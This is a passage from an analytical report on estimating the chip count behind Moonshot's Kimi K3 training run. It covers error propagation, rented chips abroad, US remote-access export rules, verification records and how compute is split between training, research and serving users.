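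The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek's own token count and chip-hours imply utilization of 35%. Anyone who starts with that token count and assumes 35% will get DeepSeek's chip-hours back, and assuming a run of about the right length will then give about the right chip count. The check confirms that the formula works when its inputs are known, but it doesn't show how far off an estimate for K3 might be, since K3's token count, utilization and duration are all unknown.

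### How the errors combine

The formula multiplies and divides, so it is easiest to follow the errors through logarithms, which turn products into sums:

ln(chips) = ln(FLOP) − ln(peak speed) − ln(utilization) − ln(time)

If the errors in these quantities are independent, the variances (squared standard deviations) of their logarithms add. The minus signs make no difference, because squaring removes them.

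Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true FLOP figure is within a factor of 2 of the estimate, either way, and that the factors for utilization and duration are 1.5 each. Take the peak speed as known. If the errors on the logarithmic scale follow a normal distribution, each 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way. That constant appears in every term and cancels out, so the factors combine directly:

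(ln K)² = (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)² = 0.480 + 0.164 + 0.164 = 0.81

The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, so K, the factor for the number of chips, is e^0.90, or about 2.5. Multiplying the three extremes instead would give 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5.

The larger factor corresponds to all three estimates being badly wrong in the same direction. Each has a 5% chance of lying beyond its upper limit, so the chance that all three do is one in 8,000. A range extending a factor of 4.5 either way would contain the true number of chips about 99.4% of the time. Anyone who calls it a 90% range greatly overstates the uncertainty and will overlook real shortfalls.

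If K3 trained on 20 trillion tokens over 75 days at 35% of the BF16 peak, the run needed 4.0 million chip-hours, or about 2,200 chips. A factor of 2.5 either way gives a 90% range of about 900 to 5,400 chips. Multiplying the extremes of the inputs together would widen the range to 490 to 9,900.

The combined error depends mostly on the largest single error, which in this example is the error in the FLOP estimate, at 59% of the variance. If Moonshot published utilization logs reliable enough to eliminate the utilization error, the combined factor would only fall from 2.5 to 2.2. A token count that reduced the FLOP error to a factor of 1.2 would lower the combined factor to 1.8. An investigator who can make only a few requests should therefore ask for the token count first.

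An uncertainty factor of 1.5 for utilization is probably too small. Around 35%, it covers 23% to 52%, which excludes Beam's 13%. The documented range of 13–50% is centered on a logarithmic scale at about 25%, with a factor of almost 2 either way. With that range, the estimate for K3 rises to 3,000 chips and the 90% range becomes 1,100 to 8,600. Unemployment Labs' range of 1,000 to 8,000 is very close to this, so it seems about right given what outsiders know.

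The rule also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is not quite true of FLOP and duration. Developers tend to give larger runs more time. If K3 took more operations than the estimate, the run probably also lasted longer, and the two errors partly cancel in the number of chips. The rule then needs another term:

(ln K)² = sum of the squares − 2 × r × ln(FLOP factor) × ln(duration factor)

Here r is the correlation between the logarithms of FLOP and duration. Setting r to 0.5 and keeping the original three factors lowers K from 2.5 to 2.1. Nobody has measured this correlation for K3, but assuming it is zero probably makes the range slightly too wide.

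### Number format as a choice between cases

Moonshot pretrained K3 in a single number format or switched formats at a known point in training, whereas utilization can take any value between its limits. Training Llama 3.1 405B was about 1.6 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. If K3 gained as much, it would have needed about 1,400 chips in FP8, compared with 2,200 in BF16.

It is better to calculate a separate range for each number format than to add the format as a fourth factor and use a middle value. The middle value would describe a format that doesn't exist, and a single range would hide the fact that a developer could remove the uncertainty about the format by showing the training configuration. With the original three factors, K3 needed between 900 and 5,400 chips if Moonshot used BF16, and between 560 and 3,400 if it used FP8.

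The utilization figure also has to be for the same number format as the peak. Combining the FP8 peak with a typical BF16 utilization would give 1,100 chips for K3 instead of 1,400. Mistakes like this make a declared stock look more adequate than it is.

### Limits on duration

Outsiders don't know how long K3's pretraining took, but they can put a limit on it. The run had to end before July 2026, with enough time left for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Moonshot is unlikely to have begun its largest run much before October 2025, when it released Kimi Linear, a small-scale test of the new kind of attention that K3 uses in modified form. The hardware suggests a similar start date, since nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks by August 2025.

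There were 269 days between the end of October and 27 July, the date by which Moonshot had promised the weights. If everything after pretraining took at least two months, pretraining lasted about 200 days at most. Providing the 4.0 million chip-hours in that time would take about 830 chips.

Such a limit removes the longest runs, and with them the smallest clusters, but doesn't affect the upper end of the chip range. A normal distribution can't represent this one-sided effect because it tapers off evenly in both directions. The simplest correction is to discard every combination of values that breaks the limit.

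The work after pretraining was also large. Moonshot applied reinforcement learning to nine complete copies of the model, one for each pairing of three subject areas with three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to imitate all nine. One experiment with million-token texts fit on a few hundred chips. If all nine copies trained at once on 300 chips each, they would have needed 2,700 chips, about as many as pretraining did. But Moonshot could have used the same chips for both stages, one after the other, which would require no extra chips but leave less time for pretraining.

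### Limits on cluster size

A developer can't shorten a run indefinitely by adding chips. Unless the batch also grows, each chip in a larger cluster has less text to process, which is why Meta's utilization fell when it doubled its cluster.

Kimi K2's layout shows how this works. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), Moonshot trained it on H800s with its layers divided into 16 stages and its experts divided among 16 groups of chips. One complete copy of the model therefore took up 256 chips, arranged as 16 parallel pipelines of 16 chips each. In the simplest schedule, the share of time that a pipeline's chips sit idle is

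idle share = (s − 1) ÷ (m + s − 1)

where s is the number of stages and m is the number of pieces of text that each pipeline receives per step.

Suppose K3 had the same layout and a batch of 8,192 texts with 8,192 tokens each, about 67 million tokens in all. 2,048 chips would form 128 pipelines with 64 texts each, and the idle share would be 19%. With 8,192 chips, the number of pipelines would rise to 512, each with 16 texts, and the idle share would rise to 48%. Four times as many chips would therefore make training only about 2.5 times as fast.

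Engineers can reduce the idle time with better schedules or larger batches, and K3's layout may differ from K2's because Blackwell chips have more memory. But beyond some batch size, adding more text improves each update less and less, so the developer has to train on more tokens to get an equally good model. For these reasons, the upper end of K3's range is less likely than the formula alone suggests. A cluster of 8,000 chips would make most sense if Moonshot trained on far more than 20 trillion tokens.

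Utilization therefore depends on cluster size, and an estimate that treats the two as independent can be inconsistent. Training on 20 trillion tokens in 30 days at 50% utilization would take about 3,900 chips, but a cluster of that size might not reach 50% with the batch size K3 used. An estimator has to assume lower utilization for larger clusters and then recalculate the number of chips.

### Adding up several models

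Unemployment Labs also adds up its best estimates for the five models, which total between 6,600 and 9,250 chips. It derives a price of $70,000 per chip from a Wall Street Journal report on chips for ByteDance in Malaysia. At that price, the chips would cost about $460 million to $650 million. Unemployment Labs puts the total at more than half a billion dollars.

Adding up estimates for several models usually gives a more precise total, because some will be too high and others too low. If the five models needed equal numbers of chips and each estimate had an independent error of a factor of 2.5, the total would be uncertain by a factor of only about 1.5. But all five estimates use 35% utilization. If Chinese developers average half that on Blackwell, every row and the total are half as large as they should be.

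Adding more models does not reduce an error that they all share. If the factor of 1.5 for utilization is common to all five models while the errors in FLOP and duration are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. With a hundred models, it would still be uncertain by a factor of at least 1.5. Token counts can have the same problem when the estimator guesses them all from one set of earlier models. Shared errors matter most when someone compares all of a country's models with its whole stock of chips, because a small difference between the totals might come entirely from one wrong assumption about utilization.

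### Simulating the whole calculation

Monte Carlo simulation can handle all these complications together. A computer picks a possible value for each unknown at random, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the chip count is.

In each round for K3, the program would choose either BF16 or FP8, then pick a token count, a utilization suited to the format, and a duration, with longer durations more likely for larger token counts. It would discard any round in which pretraining lasted more than 200 days, and it could lower the utilization for very large clusters. After 100,000 rounds, it would report the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. When run for several models, it would pick the shared part of the utilization error once per round and apply it to all of them.

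With only the three independent factors from the example, a simulation gives the same answer as the formula, so a correct program should reproduce the factor of 2.5. With an even chance of BF16 and FP8 added, 90% of the results for K3 fall between about 650 and 4,600 chips. The even chance and all the input ranges are judgements. More rounds make the result smoother but can't correct a bad assumption, so a published estimate should include the input ranges to let a developer dispute specific ones.

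### Guessing the number of tokens

The factor of 2 for FLOP came from assuming that K3 trained on 10 to 40 trillion tokens. Published token counts for other models show how rough this assumption is. The last column takes each model's ratio of tokens to active parameters and applies it to K3.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per active parameter | K3's tokens at the same ratio |
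|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 248 | 26 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 364 | 38 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 42 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 50 trillion |
| Solar Open 2 | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 667 | 69 trillion |

The most similar model can be a very good or quite poor guide to how many tokens a model was trained on. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 are similar in size, and their token counts differ by only 5%. A.X K2 is also about the same size, but SK Telecom trained it on little more than half as many tokens. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* attributes this to a smaller and better selection of text. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar reduction for another Korean model, from a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion.

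There are also two reasonable ways to extend these figures to a larger model, and they give different ranges. If developers train on whatever good text they have, K3's token count should be similar to the others, between 8 and 20 trillion. If they scale up the data with the model, it should be between 26 and 69 trillion. The full range, 8 to 69 trillion, extends a factor of 2.9 either side of its geometric mean. Training on 69 trillion tokens would require about 7,700 chips running at 35% of the BF16 peak for 75 days, close to the upper limit in Unemployment Labs' table.

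K3's training compute could also be guessed from its capability. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls predictably as training compute increases, so in principle someone could measure K3's loss and work out the compute. But loss changes so slowly that a small error in measuring it produces a large error in the compute estimate. In the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so a 1% error in the loss becomes a 22% error in compute, and a 5% error becomes a factor of 2.7. The exponent is different for newer models, but the problem remains. An outsider would also need Moonshot's own test text, because a model's loss depends heavily on the text it has to predict.

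Better methods also shift the curve. Moonshot reports that K3's design and training recipe are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, meaning that they reach the same loss with about 40% of the training operations. An outsider who calibrated a scaling law on K2 and applied it correctly to K3 would overestimate K3's compute by the same factor. With 20 trillion tokens, they would calculate that K3 needed 5,500 chips when 2,200 were enough. K2 and K3 came from the same developer a year apart, so the error could easily be larger between models from different companies. Such errors usually make chips seem to be missing from the declaration.

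Benchmark scores are even less reliable, because developers can train for particular skills. On Ko-GDPval, a test of office work in Korean, Solar Open 2 scores 86.8, up from 3.4 for its predecessor, and essentially matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yet the 6ND rule puts Solar Open 2's training compute at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Unemployment Labs' chip estimate implies for V4-Pro. This is an extreme case, because Solar Open 2's developer designed its training around this kind of work. An average over many benchmarks would be harder to raise in this way.

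Even a good average has to be compared with those of models whose compute is known, and few such models score close to K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 on its general index, between Claude Opus 4.8 at 55.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the training compute of those models. The next-highest open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. A curve fitted to models with known compute would have to extend beyond most of its data to reach K3, and the error grows the further it extends.

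Nobody has published a test of capability-based estimates on a model like K3. An uncertainty of a factor of 4 either way in the FLOP seems reasonable, since it allows for both a factor of 2.5 in efficiency and a 5% error in the loss. The next table keeps the middle estimate of 2,200 chips and the factors of 1.5 for utilization and duration, and changes only what the estimator knows about tokens.

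| Basis for the FLOP estimate | Factor for FLOP | Factor for chips | 90% range for K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable token count | close to 1 | 1.8 | 1,200–3,900 |
| Assumed 10–40 trillion tokens | 2 | 2.5 | 900–5,400 |
| Ratios and counts from other models | 2.9 | 3.4 | 660–7,400 |
| Capability | 4 | 4.5 | 490–9,900 |

Moonshot has not declared a stock of Blackwell chips to compare with these ranges. If it declared 1,000, that would look too small to someone who knew that K3 had trained on 20 trillion tokens, but it would fit the other three ranges. Even if the company's own stock were clearly too small, the foreign rentals that Ferreira reported could make up the difference.

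## Chips that Moonshot and ByteDance rent outside China

A developer can train a model on chips it has never owned or imported by renting servers in a foreign data centre, copying its software and training data onto them, and downloading the finished weights. The rented chips don't appear in the developer's purchase records or in its home country's import records. If the developer's own stock is too small to have trained the model, the difference may therefore come from a rental that was legal at the time.

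Moving the data is not much of an obstacle. At four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens of text take up 80 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about a week. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes in 4-bit form and could be sent back in about three hours. Images and video take up much more space, and at least one company moved them by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, roughly as many as K3's pretraining is likely to have needed.

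### The allegations about Moonshot

In July 2026, the month K3 came out, the US government alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand. The government has not published evidence for either claim. The Blackwell trace in K3's weights gives some support to the claim about the type of chip, but it can't show whether Moonshot bought or rented the chips.

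US law treated buying and renting chips differently. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. If Moonshot bought GB300s without a licence, somebody probably broke the rules, wherever the servers were. If it rented time on servers that a Thai company had lawfully bought for itself, the rental alone needed no US licence in July 2026.

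The phrase "used others in Thailand" could also describe servers that Moonshot owned and kept in someone else's building, an arrangement called colocation. That would count as a purchase under the export rules. An investigator would therefore need to know who owned the Thai servers as well as who logged in to them.

Moonshot is also accused of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. Even if Moonshot did this, it still had to process every training token on its own or rented hardware, so the 6ND count for K3 stays the same. But distillation could make K3 more capable than its training compute would suggest, and an estimate based on benchmark scores would then overstate the number of chips.

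### Reported rentals by ByteDance, Tencent and INF Tech

The largest reported arrangement belongs to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, in about 500 systems belonging to a company called Aolani Cloud. That is 72 chips per system, the size of a GB200 rack. Running together, those chips would supply the estimated 4.0 million chip-hours for K3's pretraining in less than five days. Nobody would train K3 that way, because utilization would fall sharply on so large a cluster, but the comparison shows that a verifier may learn little about what a developer can train from its domestic stock.

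The press reported two smaller arrangements in late 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The telecoms company Indosat had bought them in 32 racks, which is consistent with that figure, since 32 racks of 72 chips hold 2,304. The Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured much of the capacity of about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company.

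These reports are about access to chips, and none establishes that a particular model was trained on a particular cluster. ByteDance's figure of 36,000 chips was also a plan. In late November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly holding back AI servers bound for Malaysia and three other countries while it worked out how to comply with new US rules, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*. A verifier who credited ByteDance with all 36,000 might be counting chips that never arrived.

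### The law before November 2026

US export rules restrict the movement of goods, software and technology, and for years the government did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* and concludes that, before the new rule, export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would require a licence.

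The 2023 licence requirement covered a Chinese cloud company that wanted to buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian company that bought the chips and rented them to a Chinese customer. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies. It added that data centres acting in good faith and otherwise following the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had.

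The business grew large on this basis. The investor and commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Malaysian data centres have become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, and argues that the US government mostly chose this system. That is a fair reading of the cloud policy, but a supplier that knew a Malaysian buyer was only a front for a Chinese company would still have been legally required to apply for a licence.

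The November rule makes the US government's view of the older deals less clear. Its statements on the legality of earlier data centres with Chinese customers are "significant but contestable", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer that explains a gap by pointing to a rental from 2025 or early 2026 has a good argument that the rental was legal, though the government may dispute it in particular cases.

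### What the new rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A week earlier, Reuters had cited three unnamed people as saying that some Chinese companies were contacting data centres to reserve capacity abroad before an expected change in the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China. A licence is also needed if a data centre takes on such customers after the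 chips arrive, and its owner or operator may then have to apply. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H200s, 333 B200s, 300 chips in GB200 racks or 200 in GB300 racks. All the reported rentals are well above that threshold.

| Tenant | Location | Reported chips | Multiple of the threshold |
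|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 (planned) | 120 |
| Tencent | Japan | Much of 15,000 | Up to 45 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 | 8 |
| Unnamed company with the hard drives | Malaysia | About 2,400, at eight per server | 3, if they were H100s |

A tenant that stays under the threshold can still train a model like DeepSeek-V3, but a model of K3's size is out of practical reach. On 300 GB200 chips running at 35% of their BF16 peak, training a model with V3's compute would take about 145 days. Training K3 on 20 trillion tokens would take about 18 months, far longer than the roughly 200 days that Moonshot can have had for pretraining.

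Renting 300 chips in each of ten buildings may not avoid the threshold, because it also applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites used together for a single training run would probably meet that description. Morrison Foerster expects the method of adding sites together to be a key issue in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

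The rule separately requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. This applies whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly. The exemption doesn't extend to the remote-access requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia may still need a licence if it rents a large cluster to ByteDance. The remote-access requirement also applies outside these five countries, for example to a Japanese data centre that serves Tencent.

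The rule requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer. ByteDance could rent thousands of chips for TikTok's recommendations under this exception, but not to train a language model. Both jobs can run on the same hardware, so someone would have to check what the chips were running, not just count them, to know whether ByteDance had stayed within the exception.

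Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The rules could change again, because this one is interim and Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, also expect more legislation.

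A stock comparison therefore needs the date of the training run. Moonshot pretrained K3 before these rules applied. If a Chinese company releases a model of similar size in late 2027 and says it rented the chips abroad, it should be possible to name a licence, an exception or a supplier whose chips fall outside US controls. If there is none, the rental itself may violate those controls.

### Subtracting the chips a developer owns

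The first step in the comparison is simple:

chips to account for = chips required − owned chips available for the run

Moonshot has not declared how many Blackwell chips it owns. Suppose it had declared 600 and could use all of them for K3. The middle estimate is that K3 needed 2,200 chips for 75 days, so rental records would have to account for the other 1,600 chips, or 2.9 million chip-hours.

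Subtracting declared chips makes the estimate much more uncertain in relative terms. The 90% range for K3 was about 900 to 5,400 chips, a sixfold spread. Subtracting the 600 declared chips leaves 300 to 4,800, a sixteenfold spread. If Moonshot had declared 1,000 chips, the lower end would fall below zero, and the company might not have needed to rent any. A verifier should calculate the remainder for the whole range before demanding an explanation for 1,600 chips in particular.

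The subtraction also assumes that the owned and rented chips could work on the same model. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so developers usually keep a run in one place. If Moonshot's 600 chips were in Beijing and the rented ones were in Thailand, the company may have pretrained K3 entirely in Thailand and used its own chips for something else. The rental records would then have to cover all 2,200 chips.

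Chinese companies can also rent chips within China, from a Chinese cloud company that imports H200s under a licence. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the importer must vet its customers, including those that use the chips remotely. A customer's own stock would look too small for the compute its model needed, although every chip it used was in the country's licensed stock.

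### Records that could account for the rest

Four kinds of record could support a claim that a developer rented the missing chips, and each leaves something open.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rental contract | Type and number of chips, location, dates | Whether the tenant used them |
| Invoices and bank payments | Chip-hours the tenant paid for | What the tenant ran |
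| Cloud logs | Which chips worked for the tenant, and when | Which model the work produced |
| Data-centre records | That the chips were there and drawing power | Who was using them |

The rental contract is the natural place to begin, but it may not be in the developer's name. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company whose engineers carried the hard drives had rented first through a Singapore subsidiary and then through a company registered in Malaysia with local directors. A search for contracts signed by the parent company would have found nothing. The new US rule may help, because it requires data centres and chip exporters to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership. If they do this properly, their files should connect a local company to its Chinese parent.

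Invoices show a number of chip-hours that can be compared with the calculation. Invoices for 3 million GB300 chip-hours in the first half of 2026 would cover the example's shortfall, while invoices for 500,000 would leave most of it unexplained. Bank payments are better evidence, because a developer and a friendly rental company could easily write a false invoice afterwards but would find it harder to fake a transfer in a bank's records.

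Logs come closest to proof because the data centre and the developer renting its chips each keep their own. At Epoch AI's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, 2.9 million chip-hours would produce about 58 failures. The data centre's repair records should list them, and the developer's training log should show interruptions at the same times. The two companies could fake matching records, but they would have to agree on dozens of dates and keep them consistent with the electricity use. At up to 1,200 watts each, 1,600 chips can draw 1.9 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, which is hard to hide in a small data centre's meter readings.

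Most of these records are privately held, in countries where a verifier may have no right to demand them. A developer's refusal to produce any does not prove that it smuggled chips, since companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep contracts secret. But the developer is the one claiming the rental, and it can show the documents confidentially. If the shortfall in declared chips is large, the claim should carry less weight the longer the developer declines to do so.

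### Counting rented chips once

If the comparison includes rented chips, someone has to decide whether they count as the owner's stock or the renter's. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company owns 36,000 chips and rents all of them to ByteDance. If the cloud company declares them because it owns them and ByteDance declares them because it uses them, the declarations add up to 72,000 chips, twice the real number.

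Double counting can hide a shortfall. If a cluster's owner and its renter each released a model that needed 2,000 chips for the same 75 days, and each cited the same 2,000 chips, both would pass if checked separately. But the two runs would need 7.2 million chip-hours and the cluster could supply only 3.6 million, so at least one company must have used other hardware.

The opposite error occurs when neither company declares the chips. The owner may leave them out because a customer controls them, and the renter because it doesn't own them. Both could defend their answers if the form asked only for "your chips". The renter's model would then seem to have needed undeclared chips even though nobody had smuggled any, and the owner's declaration would also be too low.

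Declarations can avoid both errors by listing ownership and rentals separately:

chips a company can use = chips owned + chips rented from others − chips rented to others

In the Malaysian example, this gives zero for the cloud company and 36,000 for ByteDance. Each rental is added to one company's count and subtracted from another's, so the total across all the companies in a market equals the number of chips owned. If it doesn't, somebody has left out one side of a rental, and serial numbers would help find which one.

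Declarations of rented chips also need to include dates. A landlord might rent 1,000 chips to one developer from January to March and the same chips to another from April to June. Both developers could truthfully say that they had used 1,000 chips that year, but adding their figures to get 2,000 would again count the same chips twice. Declaring chip-hours avoids this error, because each developer used about 2.2 million chip-hours and the landlord's 1,000 chips could supply both amounts in turn.

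Governments would face the same choice if they declared chips to one another. If an American company owned a cluster in Malaysia and rented it to a Chinese developer, each of the three states would have a reason to count the cluster or to leave it to the others. Location is probably the best basis for the main count, because the host state can let inspectors into the building. The declarations would still have to record the Chinese developer's use of the cluster. Otherwise, the developer's model could appear to need chips that China didn't have, even if China's declaration was complete.

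## Everything else the chips do at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

A developer rarely uses all the chips it owns or rents for one training run. Comparing the chips a run required with the whole declared stock assumes that the developer stopped everything else, such as serving users and running experiments, during the run. Company accounts give some idea of how much this assumption favors the developer.

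### Final runs as a share of research spending

Most of a developer's research compute goes into work that outsiders never see. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. They counted both pretraining and post-training as part of a final training run.

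| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. MiniMax and Z.ai reported their spending in the documents for their January 2026 listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The OpenAI figure is an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

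The filings don't give the cost of individual training runs, so Denain and Wu used the chip formula to estimate each model's chip-hours and multiplied them by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. They assumed utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. Because companies pay for research before a model comes out, Denain and Wu matched each year's spending with models released one quarter later.

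They then ran a simulation with 50,000 draws, each applying one price and one utilization to every model, which treats errors in both as shared by all of a company's models. The resulting ranges are wide. For example, without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. One of those models, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

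### Problems with the three percentages

Denain and Wu give two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. They do not explain the difference, and establishing which range produced the published shares would require the simulation's code. The geometric mean is 10% for the first range and about 3% for the second, so the same reinforcement learning would take about three times as much chip time under the second. For a model that used a tenth of its operations on reinforcement learning, the whole run would take about 44% more chip time.

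MiniMax's spending is also uncertain. Denain and Wu put the company's R&D compute at $141 million for a twelve-month period, but Epoch AI separately lists $142 million for only nine of those months, January to September 2025. Unless the two figures define R&D compute differently, one of them is wrong. If MiniMax spent at the same rate in the other three months, its total for the twelve months was about $189 million, and final runs took 17% of that, not 22.6%.

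The utilization assumption may also make the Chinese shares too high. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 imply 35% utilization, the top of the range Denain and Wu used for pretraining. At the middle of their range, about 23%, V3's pretraining would have taken roughly 4 million chip-hours instead of the 2.66 million DeepSeek reported. If MiniMax and Z.ai trained as efficiently as DeepSeek, their final runs took about 15% and 8% of R&D spending. Z.ai's share could be lower still, because its reported figure covers only fees to outside compute providers, not hardware it owns.

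Denain and Wu made a smaller mistake in the peak speeds. For MiniMax-M2, the only model in the sample trained in FP8, they used the 8-bit peak of the slower version of the H800, but their 16-bit peak is for the faster version. Using the faster version's 8-bit peak would lower M2's estimated cost by 24%.

Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run because engineers wait between jobs, fix bugs and restart failures. If final runs take 12.3% of the chip time at 30% utilization, and everything else runs at 15%, final runs account for about 22% of the FLOP. This matters little for a chip budget, since a company pays for a rented chip by the hour whether or not it is doing useful work. A verifier only has to avoid applying the spending percentages to FLOP.

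### The chips that serve users

These percentages exclude inference, which means running finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and gave R&D a larger share in 2024. With an even split, final runs that took 9.6% of R&D compute would take about 5% of the total.

DeepSeek has published a count of the chips it used to serve users. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the disclosure, V3 and R1 ran on an average of 226.75 servers over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025, with a peak of 278. Each server held eight H800s, so DeepSeek was using 1,814 chips on average and 2,224 at the peak.

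The cost figure that DeepSeek published with this count can't independently confirm it, because DeepSeek evidently calculated the cost from the average number of chips. ThePrint reports a daily inference cost of $87,072 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, which works out to 43,536 chip-hours, or exactly 1,814 chips running for 24 hours. The figures also cover only one day, about five weeks after R1 came out, and the load on other days may have been quite different.

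DeepSeek said it served users on "all nodes" during the daytime peak and returned some of them to research and training at night. If "all nodes" means every server it had, its entire H800 fleet was 2,224 chips, close to the "just over 2,000" that its engineers said they could connect for V3. The phrase could equally mean all the servers set aside for serving users, and Patel and colleagues believed the company had access to around 10,000 H800s. Either way, DeepSeek had at least 2,224 H800s in February 2025.

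The share of compute spending that goes to inference varies widely among other companies. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for R&D, so inference was 40% of the two combined. The share was 21% at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 5% at Z.ai in the first six. The Anthropic figures are based on press reports of its finances, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

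In its filing for a US stock-market listing, Anthropic reported compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of this went to R&D and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Either the serving share fell after 2025 or the earlier estimate was too high.

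At MiniMax, serving seems to be growing faster than research. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows R&D expenses of $296.9 million, up 139% in a year, mainly because of cloud services for training. The cost of sales, which should include most of the cost of running models for customers, rose 258% to $95.8 million. That is 32 cents for every dollar of R&D, compared with 22 cents a year before. Both totals include other costs, such as share-based pay, so they can't be converted directly into numbers of chips.

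### A budget for a fleet like DeepSeek's

A fleet budget lists everything the chips do in a year and adds up the chip-hours. The one below is for an imaginary company that trains one model like V3 a year and serves as many users as DeepSeek did in February 2025. Dividing V3's 2.788 million chip-hours by training's share of R&D at each of the three companies gives the imaginary company's total R&D, which is 12 million chip-hours at MiniMax's 22.6% and 29 million at OpenAI's 9.6%.

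| Use | Chip-hours a year (millions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 2.8 | DeepSeek's figure for V3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.15 | The cost DeepSeek gave for R1, at $2 per chip-hour |
| Synthetic data | 0.2–0.7 | One trillion tokens written by a model of V3's size |
| Experiments and idle research time | 9–26 | The rest of the R&D total |
| Serving users | 15.9 | 1,814 chips all year |
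| Idle serving chips | 0–3.6 | The difference between average and peak load |
| Total | 28–49 | |

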